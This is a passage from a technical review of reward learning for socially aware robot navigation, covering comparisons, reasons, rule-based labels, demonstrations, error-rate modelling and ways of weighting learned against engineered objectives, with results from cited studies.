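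Nayak and colleagues avoid the language model by having people tick reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Their data come from a simulated off-road robot driving around fixed obstacles, with no people present. Both clips in a query have the same start, goal and obstacles. The reward network has a second output that predicts which reasons the person ticked for the preferred clip, and training reduces both outputs' errors together. They hope that a network that has to recognise safe clearance will also use it in the reward. A third term in the loss penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps.

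The researchers trained policies on the navigation reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators, who did not know which policy had produced which path, then chose between matched paths. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without a collision and how often annotators chose its paths.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen, weight 0.2 |
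|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Adding either reasons or the penalty clearly improved on comparisons alone. With the penalty in place, adding reasons made no clear difference to the annotators' choices, and it raised success at one weight but lowered it at the other. However, the full method gave the most clearance from obstacles at both weights. An engineer with limited time should add the penalty first, because it requires no extra work from annotators or anyone else.

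In a separate test on four new scenes, the policy with the learned reward succeeded in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the navigation reward alone. Its paths were about the same length. The difference is encouraging, but three annotators' judgments of paths around obstacles cannot show how bystanders would feel about the robot.

### Labels from a designer's rules

SPLC, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses rules instead of people to label pairs. The rules compare segments on collisions first and progress second, and use time spent dangerously close to pedestrians only to break exact ties in progress. A segment that wins on collisions gets a label of 0.9. One that wins on progress gets 0.7, adjusted by up to 0.1 for the difference in time spent dangerously close to pedestrians, so its label never falls below 0.6.

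The labels also don't depend on how much more progress a segment made, so a lead of one centimetre gets the same 0.7 as a lead of one metre. None of these rules represents a preference like that of the person in the two-feature example, who would accept a 2-metre detour but not a 4-metre one.

Chen and colleagues applied the rules to 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from recordings of a simulated robot driving among six pedestrians. The pedestrians moved according to ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, and received a new destination whenever they reached the old one. The researchers then trained policies on the recorded driving with three learning algorithms and ran each policy 500 times. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal with SPLC, a hand-written reward, and a reward from earlier work that used human labels.

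| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled reward | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With IQL, SPLC's lead over the hand-written reward is six runs in 500, which could be chance. With the other two algorithms the lead is large. SPLC's results also vary much less between algorithms than the hand-written reward's, which is an advantage for anyone who needs a reward that trains reliably. A TurtleBot4 using the IQL policy also reached its target among five real pedestrians, in a demonstration rather than a measured trial.

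These results don't show that people prefer SPLC's driving. The tests measured success, collisions, running out of time and travel time, which are close to what the rules reward. A person who labelled pairs by comfort might have favoured slower or wider paths, and a robot trained on those labels would score worse on these tests even if it drove as that person wanted. With TD3BC, the robot trained on the human-labelled reward had slightly fewer collisions than with SPLC (7.0% against 7.4%) but ran out of time in 31% of runs. That could reflect such a preference, but it could equally mean that the human-labelled reward was poor.

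Chen and colleagues argue that rules avoid the subjectivity of human annotators, but putting progress ahead of personal space is itself a subjective judgement, which one designer has made for everybody. The learned reward is best thought of as a neural network's approximation of an engineered objective. To find out whether it also reflects human preference, the designer could show people a few hundred of the same pairs and compare their answers with those the rules give, particularly when the faster segment is also the more dangerous one.

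### Accurate predictions and the wrong reward

A reward model can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still produce a robot that fails at its task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot arms on three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers used the true reward to generate more than 52,000 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

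| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher returns than the successful ones, so the problem was the reward and not the learning algorithm. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head. That is the right direction until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the trained robot kept going. A navigation robot could make the same mistake if every recorded goal lay to the north. A reward that increased towards the north would predict the comparisons well, but the robot would drive past its goal.

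Training a policy exposes such errors because training searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward, including driving that appears in no recording. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with good performance in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The test pairs contained no spinning, so the accuracy looked fine.

Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs, errors in the answers and missing inputs all made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs from the reaching task improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Errors in the answers did damage that validation accuracy did not reflect, and one model with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%. Missing inputs did even more harm. When the feeding model had no inputs describing the food, success fell from 97% to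 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping anything on it. If bystanders mind being approached from behind and the robot cannot tell which way they are facing, its reward model will similarly link their discomfort to some other input.

Later work calls this reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the trained player could learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

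Stated reasons may help here if the model has to use them. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. They turned each reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's internal representation of a clip. Training then made the part of each clip's score along that direction explain the choice, and kept the rest of the score equal for both clips. This is stricter than the second output that Nayak and colleagues added, which need not affect the reward.

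The researchers trained reward models on two tasks, then swapped the colours. On the picking task, accuracy fell from 95% to 60% for an ordinary reward model and from 99% to 82% for a model trained with reasons for the comparisons. A version with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still reached 78%. Software generated all the reasons, and they were always correct, so explanations from people will probably help less.

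### Checks before and after training

These failures suggest three checks beyond ordinary held-out accuracy:

1. **Unseen scenes.** Hold out whole rooms, crowd arrangements and participants. If the engineer holds out random pairs instead, the same path can appear in both the training and test sets. Goals should lie in directions that the training data lack, and some people should stand where nobody stood before.
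2. **Altered irrelevant features.** Take pairs the model predicts correctly, change something that should not matter, such as the colour of the floor or the position of the map's origin, and score them again. If the difference between the two returns moves by 0.1, the predicted probability changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is harmless. A reversed prediction means that the model has learned a shortcut. The engineer should also change something that does matter, such as clearance, to confirm that the score responds. Mirroring the scene is a fair test only if people have no preference for one side.
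3. **The highest-scoring paths after training.** Train a policy, pick out the paths to which the reward model gives the highest returns, and watch them. Returns far above anything in the training data are a warning, because the model has no evidence about driving that good. The engineer should then show people these paths next to ordinary successful ones. If people prefer the ordinary paths, their answers go into the training data, and the engineer fits the reward and trains the policy again.

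The third check takes the most work, but it is the only one that examines how the trained policy drives. Tien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalising the policy for straying from the recorded driving, but the results got worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty as well.

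## Estimating one reward from demonstrations and comparisons together

In the detour example, two answers showed that the most extra distance the person would accept to avoid a close pass was between 2 and 4 metres. Suppose the same person now drives the robot through another room, where the shortest way round a bystander is 3 metres longer than the close pass, and they take the detour. If they drove perfectly, they must accept at least 3 extra metres to avoid a close pass, so the range shrinks to between 3 and 4.

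A demonstration gives more information than a comparison, but it also includes the demonstrator's mistakes. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post, an experienced robot user moves a robot arm with a joystick, but the motion is choppy and the arm stops short of its goal. Judging which of two recorded motions gets closer to the goal doesn't require skill with a joystick. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses demonstrations to find roughly the right reward and comparisons to refine it.

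### The joint likelihood

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both kinds of evidence as choices from a set, in which better options are exponentially more likely. For a comparison the set contains two paths, and for a demonstration it contains every path the robot could have driven. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes ratings and corrections in the same framework. If the reward R is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, Bayes' rule gives

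probability of θ ∝ prior(θ) × D × C

- D has one factor for each demonstration: exp(β_D × R(demonstrated path)) ÷ Z(θ).
- C has one Bradley–Terry factor for each answer, with both returns multiplied by β_C.

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β_D × R) over all the paths available to the demonstrator. β_D describes how reliably the person drives, and β_C how reliably they choose between paths. At zero, the person acts at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. Multiplying the factors assumes that each mistake is independent of the others.

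In the detour example the only unknown is c, the cost of a close pass in metres. If the demonstrator had just two options, the demonstration contributes

P(detour) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−β_D × (c − 3))]

Suppose the two earlier answers were certainly right, and every value of c between 2 and 4 was equally likely before the demonstration. The table shows how the assumed error rate changes the conclusion.

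| Chance of driving a path that is 1 metre worse | β_D | Resulting chance that c is above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 85% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 78% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 66% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Even a 5% error rate leaves a 22% chance that c is below 3. If c is 2.9, the detour is only 10 centimetres worse than the close pass, so a fairly good driver will often take the detour.

This demonstration gives information about c only through Z, because without Z the factor is exp(−3β_D) for every c. If the weight on length were also unknown, the detour would even count as evidence that the person likes long paths when Z is left out. The printed formula for DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, omits Z, which would be harmless only if Z were the same for all weights. An engineer who uses the method for navigation should restore Z, at least approximately, by summing over a sample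 of alternative paths.

Z takes a lot of computation for complex tasks. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) estimated that a standard Bayesian method would need more than ten hours of policy training to test one candidate reward for an Atari game. They replaced the demonstration factor with Bradley–Terry factors for ranked pairs of demonstrations. After training most of the reward network and holding that part fixed, they could generate 100,000 candidates on a laptop in about five minutes.

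The rankings can come from people or from added noise, as in D-REX. Noise can produce thousands of pairs, while a person may answer only a few dozen queries. When the two are combined, giving the noise-ranked pairs a lower β, or counting each as a small fraction of an answer, keeps them from outweighing the person's answers.

### Setting the error rates

Suppose the true penalty for a close pass is equivalent to 2.5 metres of extra travel, and the driver took the 3-metre detour by mistake. If the engineer assumes perfect driving, the estimate rules out 2.5, and no later answer can restore it. If the engineer instead assumes a 20% error rate for both driving and choosing, one answer favouring the close pass over the same detour exactly cancels the demonstration's effect on the estimate.

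Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating β harmed the learned reward much more than underestimating it. They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if β is the same for both. A nearly random driver usually produces a path that reveals little, whereas the robot can choose two paths to compare that would distinguish between the remaining candidate rewards. They therefore criticise the common practice of always starting with demonstrations.

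They estimate β by asking people to follow a reward the researchers know. In navigation, an engineer could tell participants that a close pass counts as 3 extra metres and have them drive ten scenes in which one route is a metre better than the other. Eight correct choices out of ten would give β_D = 1.39, by the same calculation as for the detour answers.

Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting β with seven people in a grid navigation task, where slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved the reward learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which kind of evidence to request. However, the sample was very small, and people following an assigned reward may behave differently from people expressing their own preferences. Fitting β also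 did not help with simulated demonstrators who were consistently too optimistic about what would happen, because β describes random errors better than systematic ones.

### How DemPref chooses its questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed DemPref further. Their version works as follows:

1. Start with all weight vectors of length 1 or less equally likely, and update these probabilities using the demonstrations.
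2. Search for the pair of paths with the highest expected information gain, after subtracting a cost for asking.
3. Stop if the result is negative for every pair.
4. Otherwise show the best pair, update the probabilities with the answer, and return to step 2.

The 2019 version used a measure called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical paths gets the highest possible score on this measure, although the answer reveals nothing. Information gain gives that pair a score of zero.

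Under the stopping rule, the robot asks a question only if the expected gain justifies the person's time, and the engineer must judge what minimum gain is enough. At the earlier point where c lies between 2 and 4, the robot cannot predict the person's answer about the 3-metre detour, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. With β_C = 1.39, the person's own inconsistency accounts for about 0.90 bits of that, leaving an expected gain of only 0.10 bits. A perfectly consistent person would provide the full bit. The robot should therefore ask if the minimum is 0.05 bits per question, but not if it is 0.15. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this minimum on 100 artificial users in their simulations.

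*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also argues that demonstrations should come before questions, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions if it already has one. This is clearly right for a single question. For a series, the proof assumes that choosing the best question each time produces the best series, which the paper acknowledges elsewhere is not guaranteed. In the paper's simulations, using the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

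Palan and colleagues added an option that would suit navigation. The person's demonstration stays on screen beside two new paths, the person ranks all three, and the top-ranked path replaces the demonstration in the next round. In simulation, this helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In those cases, ten rounds achieved as much as about 20 ordinary questions for a lunar lander and well over 25 for a car.

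### Experiments with cars and robot arms

The main simulations covered a car on a highway, a lunar lander and a robot arm reaching for a target. Software supplied both the demonstrations and the answers. One demonstration and ten answers brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as 30 answers alone did for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

Three demonstrations were better than one for the lander, but for the car they were better only in the early rounds. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers attribute this to poor demonstrations, since the arm is hard to control. But planning software produced the demonstrations in all three tasks, so human difficulty controlling the arm cannot be the reason. Leaving out Z may have contributed, because every extra demonstration adds to the resulting error.

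Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the arm trained with DemPref significantly better at the task and preferred training it that way. The arm trained on demonstrations alone often avoided the block so strongly that it never reached for the target.

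Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier, partly because the software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions. The study also had no group that used only comparisons, so it shows that the questions helped but not that the demonstration did.

Bıyık and colleagues ran two further studies to compare the ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about the real arm. Both groups found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and the first group also preferred the final motions learned from them. The car task, set on a highway, is the closest to navigation, and its features cover speed, heading, lane position and distance to other cars. None of these studies had a robot moving among pedestrians.

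### Demonstrations as material for questions in FAPL

Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning (FAPL), by Wang and colleagues, uses both demonstrations and comparisons to learn social navigation, but without a joint likelihood. The demonstrations affect the reward only when people compare them with something else.

The robot begins by exploring. For each state it reaches, it earns

exploration reward = ln(1 + average distance to the most similar states visited so far)

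A state identical to earlier ones gets no reward, while one at an average distance of 2 from them gets 1.1. The process ran for 3,000 episodes, and the researchers set aside the first 1,000 as too incoherent to show people. They added their 500 keyboard demonstrations to the rest and called the combined set hybrid experience.

When raters compare segments from this collection, a good demonstration shows them what the robot can do, and they can prefer another segment to a clumsy demonstration. After each update, the reward model rescores all the stored driving, including the demonstrations, so that the policy trains on it with current rewards.

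Wang and colleagues tested FAPL in 500 new simulated scenes for each of three crowd sizes. The table compares it with three earlier methods that use a hand-written reward, and with a version of FAPL without hybrid experience. The first three columns show the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 metres of a person.

| Method | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people | Time to goal, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
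| CADRL | 20.3% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 34.7 s |
| SARL | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 32.5 s |
| RGL | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% | 27.4 s |
| Comparisons without hybrid experience | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 28.7 s |
| FAPL | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 30.1 s |

The gap between FAPL and the hand-written reward is very large, but the test favoured FAPL. The hand-written reward penalises the robot only within 0.2 metres of a person, so it did not directly penalise the three earlier methods for distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres, which the test counts as uncomfortable.

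The comparison with the second-to-last row is fairer because both versions learned from the same number of human answers. Hybrid experience reduced the time the robot spent close to people in every crowd, but trips took one or two seconds longer. The researchers removed exploration and demonstrations together, so the results do not show how much the demonstrations contributed. The simulated pedestrians also ignored the robot. Ten people later rated a real robot that used the method.

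### Pretraining with D-REX rankings

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) also use demonstrations to pretrain the reward network before anyone answers a comparison question. They first train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then apply D-REX, but run the noisy clone inside the dynamics model. They also rank every demonstration above every run of the clone.

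These rankings provide an initial reward, and questions then refine it. The paths in the questions also come from the dynamics model, so the robot does not have to drive them. This is appealing for a robot that works near people, because the noisy runs happen only in software. But the model would have to predict how people move in response to the robot, and none of the test tasks involved pedestrians.

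In a simple maze, the researchers gave every version 60 answers and varied the number of training runs. With two demonstrations, the simulated robot reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 18 training runs. Without demonstrations, it never succeeded after 18 training runs, succeeded in 9 of 16 tests after 24, and always succeeded after 30. In a harder task, where the robot saw the maze as an image, ten demonstrations raised the number of successful tests from 4 to 11 out of 16, with 1,000 answers in both cases.

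These results show that demonstrations can reduce the driving needed during training. They don't show how many questions demonstrations save, because the number of answers was the same with and without them. The reduction in driving also leaves out the 1,000 runs used to train the dynamics model for the simple maze. A competing method without such a model needed 350 runs to succeed every time, so the dynamics model reduces total runs only if the engineer reuses it for several users. Software gave all the answers, made no mistakes, and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.

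### When people drive one way and choose another

Everything so far assumes that demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same reward. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 people in a driving simulator. Participants first drove, then in a later session rode as passengers and rated four driving styles, without being told that one was their own. On average they preferred a significantly more defensive style than the one they had demonstrated.

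In each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their actual style. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a similar preference for less aggressive driving in a survey of 352 people.

The direction of the difference may not carry over from passengers in a car to bystanders near a robot. A joystick driver may leave extra room because the robot is hard to control, or less room because they know where it will go next. The engineer can find out by including a person's own demonstrations in the queries without telling them. The recordings need smoothing first, because participants in Basu and colleagues' pilot study recognised their own driving from the quirks of the simulator's controls.

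Repeated demonstrations and comparisons help to distinguish a real conflict between the two from a slip. Suppose the person drives the 3-metre detour in five scenes out of five, but in comparisons chooses the close pass over such a detour eight times out of ten. With β_C = 1.39, the comparisons alone imply that a close pass is as bad as 2 metres of extra travel. If the person drove by the same trade-off, with the same β, they would take the detour only 20% of the time, and the chance of five detours in a row would be 0.03%.

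The joint likelihood does not reveal this conflict. With the same β for both sources, it pools 7 choices of the detour and 8 of the close pass and gives an estimated cost of 2.9 metres, far from what the person chose when watching. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* sets β 50 times higher for answers than for demonstrations. With that ratio, the estimate is 2.02 metres, close to the answers. But such a low β_D also hides the disagreement, because five detours in a row could then easily be chance. Fitting a separate reward to each source before combining them would reveal it.

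When raters disagree with a demonstration, FAPL gives priority to the raters' judgement, since a demonstration that loses its comparisons counts against the behaviour it shows. Liu and colleagues' method uses rankings from demonstrations only to initialise the network, then trains it on the raters' answers alone. Those answers should therefore prevail in the situations they cover, but elsewhere the robot may still behave as the demonstrator did, for example in a doorway where nobody has compared paths.

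For a robot that has to be comfortable to stand next to, people's answers to path comparisons are usually a better guide than demonstrations, provided that those people saw the paths from a bystander's position. The engineer should still check each kind of scene separately. In one of Basu and colleagues' four tasks, changing lanes around a slow car, participants on average preferred a more aggressive driving style than their own.

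## Balancing human-derived and engineered objectives

Someone who compares two successful paths gives no information about how bad it would be never to arrive. The engineer therefore has to combine the human-derived objective with engineered ones, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and saving time. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

total reward = w × learned reward + (1 − w) × navigation reward

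In their virtual-reality study, de Heuvel and colleagues set w to 0.2.

### What a weight of 0.2 does

How much people's answers influence the robot depends on the size and frequency of the two rewards as well as their weights, so a weight of 0.2 does not necessarily give those answers a fifth of the influence. Suppose the learned reward lies between −1 and 1 at every step, the robot receives 20 points once for reaching the goal, and the trip takes 49 steps. After weighting, the learned reward can add or subtract up to 0.2 × 49 = 9.8 points, while reaching the goal adds 0.8 × 20 = 16. Two paths of this length can therefore differ by up to 19.6 points in learned reward, which is more than the robot receives for reaching the goal. On a trip twice as long, the learned reward can add or subtract twice as much, while the goal reward stays the same.

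If both paths reach the goal, the 16 points cancel out. The difference between the paths' total rewards then depends only on the learned reward and the smaller terms in the navigation reward, which in the virtual-reality study were penalties for time, jerky motion and crossing one's own path. With a weight of 0.2, the learned reward can therefore almost completely determine which successful path the robot takes.

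The scale of a learned reward also depends partly on how consistently people answered, because under the Bradley–Terry model more consistent answers produce larger differences in return. If refitting the reward to more consistent answers doubles its values, a weight of 0.2 has the effect that 0.33 had before. Comparing the 0.06 used with EnQuery to the 0.2 used here therefore requires knowing the scale of each reward.

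Before training, the engineer can run an existing policy in a few hundred scenes and calculate the weighted learned and navigation returns for every successful path. If the learned return varies by about 4 points between paths and the navigation return by about 0.5, the learned reward will almost always determine which path scores higher. Dividing each reward by its typical variation before weighting makes the weights easier to interpret, but the engineer has to repeat this whenever the reward model changes.

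### Rewards that pay for lingering

A learned reward that is positive during ordinary driving encourages the robot to take longer. If the reward is +1 per step with a weight of 0.2, 80 extra steps earn 16 points, as much as reaching the goal. With a 300-step limit and no discounting or time penalty, driving directly to the goal earns at most 9.8 + 16 = 25.8 points, while circling in a high-scoring spot until time runs out earns 60. A robot that circles and then reaches the goal at the last moment earns 76. Its success rate would look perfect, but its trips would take six times as long as necessary. A return that keeps rising during training while trips get longer is a sign of this problem.

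Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many such failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up. They mention a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race. Comparing clips of equal length does not prevent this, because a constant reward per step adds the same total to both clips and cancels out.

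The engineer can subtract a constant so that the best possible step earns 0, or add a time penalty. In this example, a time penalty of 0.25 per step, multiplied by its weight of 0.8, cancels the 0.2 points that a perfect step earns. However, penalties can encourage the robot to end the run early, because a collision that ends the run also stops the penalties. If the robot loses 10 points per step and 1,000 for a collision, then a robot stuck behind an obstacle for more than 100 steps, or 20 seconds at five steps a second, would lose less by crashing immediately. Before training, the engineer should therefore calculate the return for an immediate crash, as well as for standing still and driving in circles.

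### Trade-offs and Pareto optimality

Even with sensible scales, choosing a fixed weight means choosing the trade-off before seeing the alternatives. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, define the standard terms for comparing them. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it, and the objective values of all such solutions form the Pareto front.

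Take four ways past the bystander, described by extra length and by closeness, again measured in metres inside the 2-metre circle:

| Path | Extra length | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| Middle pass | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| Wide pass | 1 m | 0 m |
| Clumsy pass | 1.2 m | 0.5 m |

The wide pass dominates the clumsy one, since it is shorter and further from the person. The other three are Pareto optimal, and choosing between them requires a preference. Yet the middle pass never has the lowest weighted sum. If the cost is w × extra length + (1 − w) × closeness, the wide pass has the lowest cost for w below 0.6 and the close pass for w above it. At w = 0.6, those two passes each have a cost of 0.6, and the middle pass has a cost of 0.76.

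A different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, scores each path only by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, here no detour and no closeness. At w = 0.6, that shortfall is 0.6 for the close and wide passes and 0.4 for the middle one, so the rule selects the middle pass. However, training with this rule improves only the worst objective at any moment and can switch abruptly between objectives. Murillo-González and colleagues therefore smooth the rule, and smooth it more when the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions. They tested this on a ground robot that had to search an area quickly while limiting its exposure.

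Most work on learned navigation rewards still uses weighted sums. If the robot jumps from one extreme to the other as the weight changes gradually, the weighted sum may be excluding sensible paths in between, or there may be no such paths, as when a person stands in the middle of a corridor and the robot has to choose a side.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, apply Pareto optimality to human comparisons. They first train a policy on a baseline reward written by the designer. They then collect comparisons of trajectories, train a reward estimator on them, and use it to produce Pareto-optimal policies that include behaviour people prefer. Starting from the baseline narrows the range of policies, so people can focus only where their attention matters most. In a user study, the researchers collected comparisons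 from real people and used them to train a policy for social navigation.

Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, makes the general argument that a single reward cannot capture most human goals and that most robot tasks already have predefined goals, such as reaching a waypoint. But training on the baseline first makes the variety of its paths important. If the baseline policy always passes people on the right, comparing its paths will not reveal who would prefer the left.

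### A reward with four parts

The study of the robot that circles a person leaves the balance open until after training. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) also presented this work under the title *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation Incorporating Demonstrations*. At every step, the robot receives four separate numbers:

- The core reward gives 125 points per metre of progress and deducts 1,000 for a collision. Its weight is always 1.
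- The demonstration penalty, between −10 and 0, comes from the reward model that the researchers trained with D-REX.
- The distance penalty, also between −10 and 0, applies within 2 metres of the person.
- The efficiency penalty is −10 at every step, so shorter trips lose less.

With d as the distance to the person in metres, the distance penalty is

−10 × (2 − d)² ÷ (2 − 0.3)²

This comes to −0.87 at 1.5 metres, −3.46 at 1 metre and −7.79 at half a metre.

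The user can change only the three penalty weights λ, which always add up to 1, so the penalties together never exceed 10 points per step. At full speed the robot covers a metre in ten steps and loses at most 100 points. It gains 125 points per metre if it drives straight towards the goal, so the total reward for such a trip is positive whatever the weights. Giving all three penalties the same range also avoids much of the confusion over scale, although the efficiency penalty applies everywhere and the distance penalty only near the person.

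Suppose the user cares about the demonstration and distance but gives efficiency no weight. Circling the person at 1 metre matches the demonstration, so it costs only the distance penalty of 3.46 per step. A wider path avoids that penalty but, say, costs 6 in demonstration penalty. Circling is better if

6 × λ_demo > 3.46 × (1 − λ_demo)

This is true once λ_demo exceeds 0.37. Over a whole trip, the number of steps matters too. If the wider path is a half circle at 2 metres, it takes about 63 steps, compared with 31 for the half circle at 1 metre. Counting these steps, and the approach and departure inside the 2-metre zone, lowers the threshold to about 0.26. Moving a slider for λ_demo from 0.2 to 0.3 could therefore change the whole path, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 might change very little.

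### Training one policy for every setting

The policy takes the weights as input, along with the laser readings and the positions of the goal and the person. The critic estimates a separate return for each objective, and training adjusts the policy to increase the weighted sum of these estimates. An extra term in the loss keeps the balance between the estimated returns in line with the requested weights.

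Storing the four rewards separately lets the algorithm reuse experience. Suppose one step receives penalties of 1 point for the demonstration, 3.46 for distance and 10 for efficiency. The weighted penalty is 2.23 for a user who divides the weight equally between demonstration and distance, and 10 for a user who wants only efficiency. The algorithm can train on the step with either set of weights without the robot driving it again. It also runs three simulations in parallel, each covering a different part of the range of weights.

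The researchers trained the policy for 600,000 steps. The start and goal were 6 to 12 metres apart, with a stationary person between them and three boxes placed at random. They then tested 33 settings of the objective weights in 100 scenes each. The robot reached the goal in all 3,300 runs without a collision or a timeout, so the true failure rate in scenes like these is probably below 0.1%. None of the settings gave weight to all three objectives at once.

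Two baselines also received the weights as an input but used a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with a single combined reward. The baseline with a discount factor of 1 succeeded in 45.4% of runs, and the one with a discount factor of 0.98 succeeded in 54.5%. Most of their failures were collisions. The comparison supports the chosen training method, but it doesn't show how much performance, if any, a policy loses by adapting to different weights, because the researchers did not train a separate policy for each setting of the weights.

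The weights had the intended effects. Trips became longer as the distance weight rose, and the robot matched the circling pattern most closely at full demonstration weight. At full distance weight, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 for a policy trained on the core reward alone, but this was still well inside the 2-metre zone where the penalty applies. The robot also drove closer to obstacles as it gave the person more room, because the core reward penalises hitting obstacles but not passing close to them.

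When a simulated person walked towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the robot avoided collisions and still responded to the distance and efficiency weights, but it swerved more sharply. In an unfamiliar corridor junction, it took the wall into account and stayed closer to the person where there was no room for more distance.

de Heuvel and colleagues then ran the policy on two real robots, the Turtlebot 2 it had trained on in simulation and a Toyota Human Support Robot it had not. Neither robot collided with anything. The Turtlebot followed the demonstrated circle more closely, while the Toyota robot kept further from the person at full distance weight. Both wavered at that setting. When the person walked towards them, they turned inwards too sharply as they passed and overshot behind the person. The researchers suggest that the policy had learned to pass a stationary person at a fixed distance,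 which taught it to link distance to angle. A walking person goes by faster and disrupts this link, so the robot turns inwards. The robots received the exact positions of the person and the goal, so the tests say little about how the policy would cope with errors in detecting people.

### Finding the weights from comparisons

Users cannot be expected to know how a demonstration weight of 0.37 changes the robot's path. In *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) let people compare paths instead of setting such numbers. Their policy takes seven adjustable numbers as input. Three concern safety: the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the shortest acceptable time to a collision with another moving robot, and the penalty for going below that time. The other four limit speed and acceleration, forwards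 and when turning.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these seven numbers, so each score applied to a setting of the robot rather than to each state it passed through. For every query, they paired a setting with a high estimated score and one whose score was high after adding the model's uncertainty. This favours settings that are good or poorly understood. Five people, three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers, made 100 comparisons of robots delivering drinks in a simulated café.

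Participants then preferred the resulting setting to a random one in 27 of 30 comparisons in simulation and 28 of 30 in a real café. Random settings are a weak baseline because some of them are very slow or hesitant. A setting chosen by an engineer would have been a stronger one. In the simulated comparisons, participants also saw figures for speed and time to collision, which they needed because these were hard to judge from the picture.

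Choi and colleagues also compared the adjustable policy with policies trained for one setting each. Across nine settings and three environments, the adjustable policy earned the higher reward in 12 of 27 cases. Its gains and losses were both sometimes large, so covering the whole range with one policy did not clearly reduce performance. However, adjusting seven numbers can produce only a limited range of behavior, and no combination of them makes the robot pass on the left, for example.

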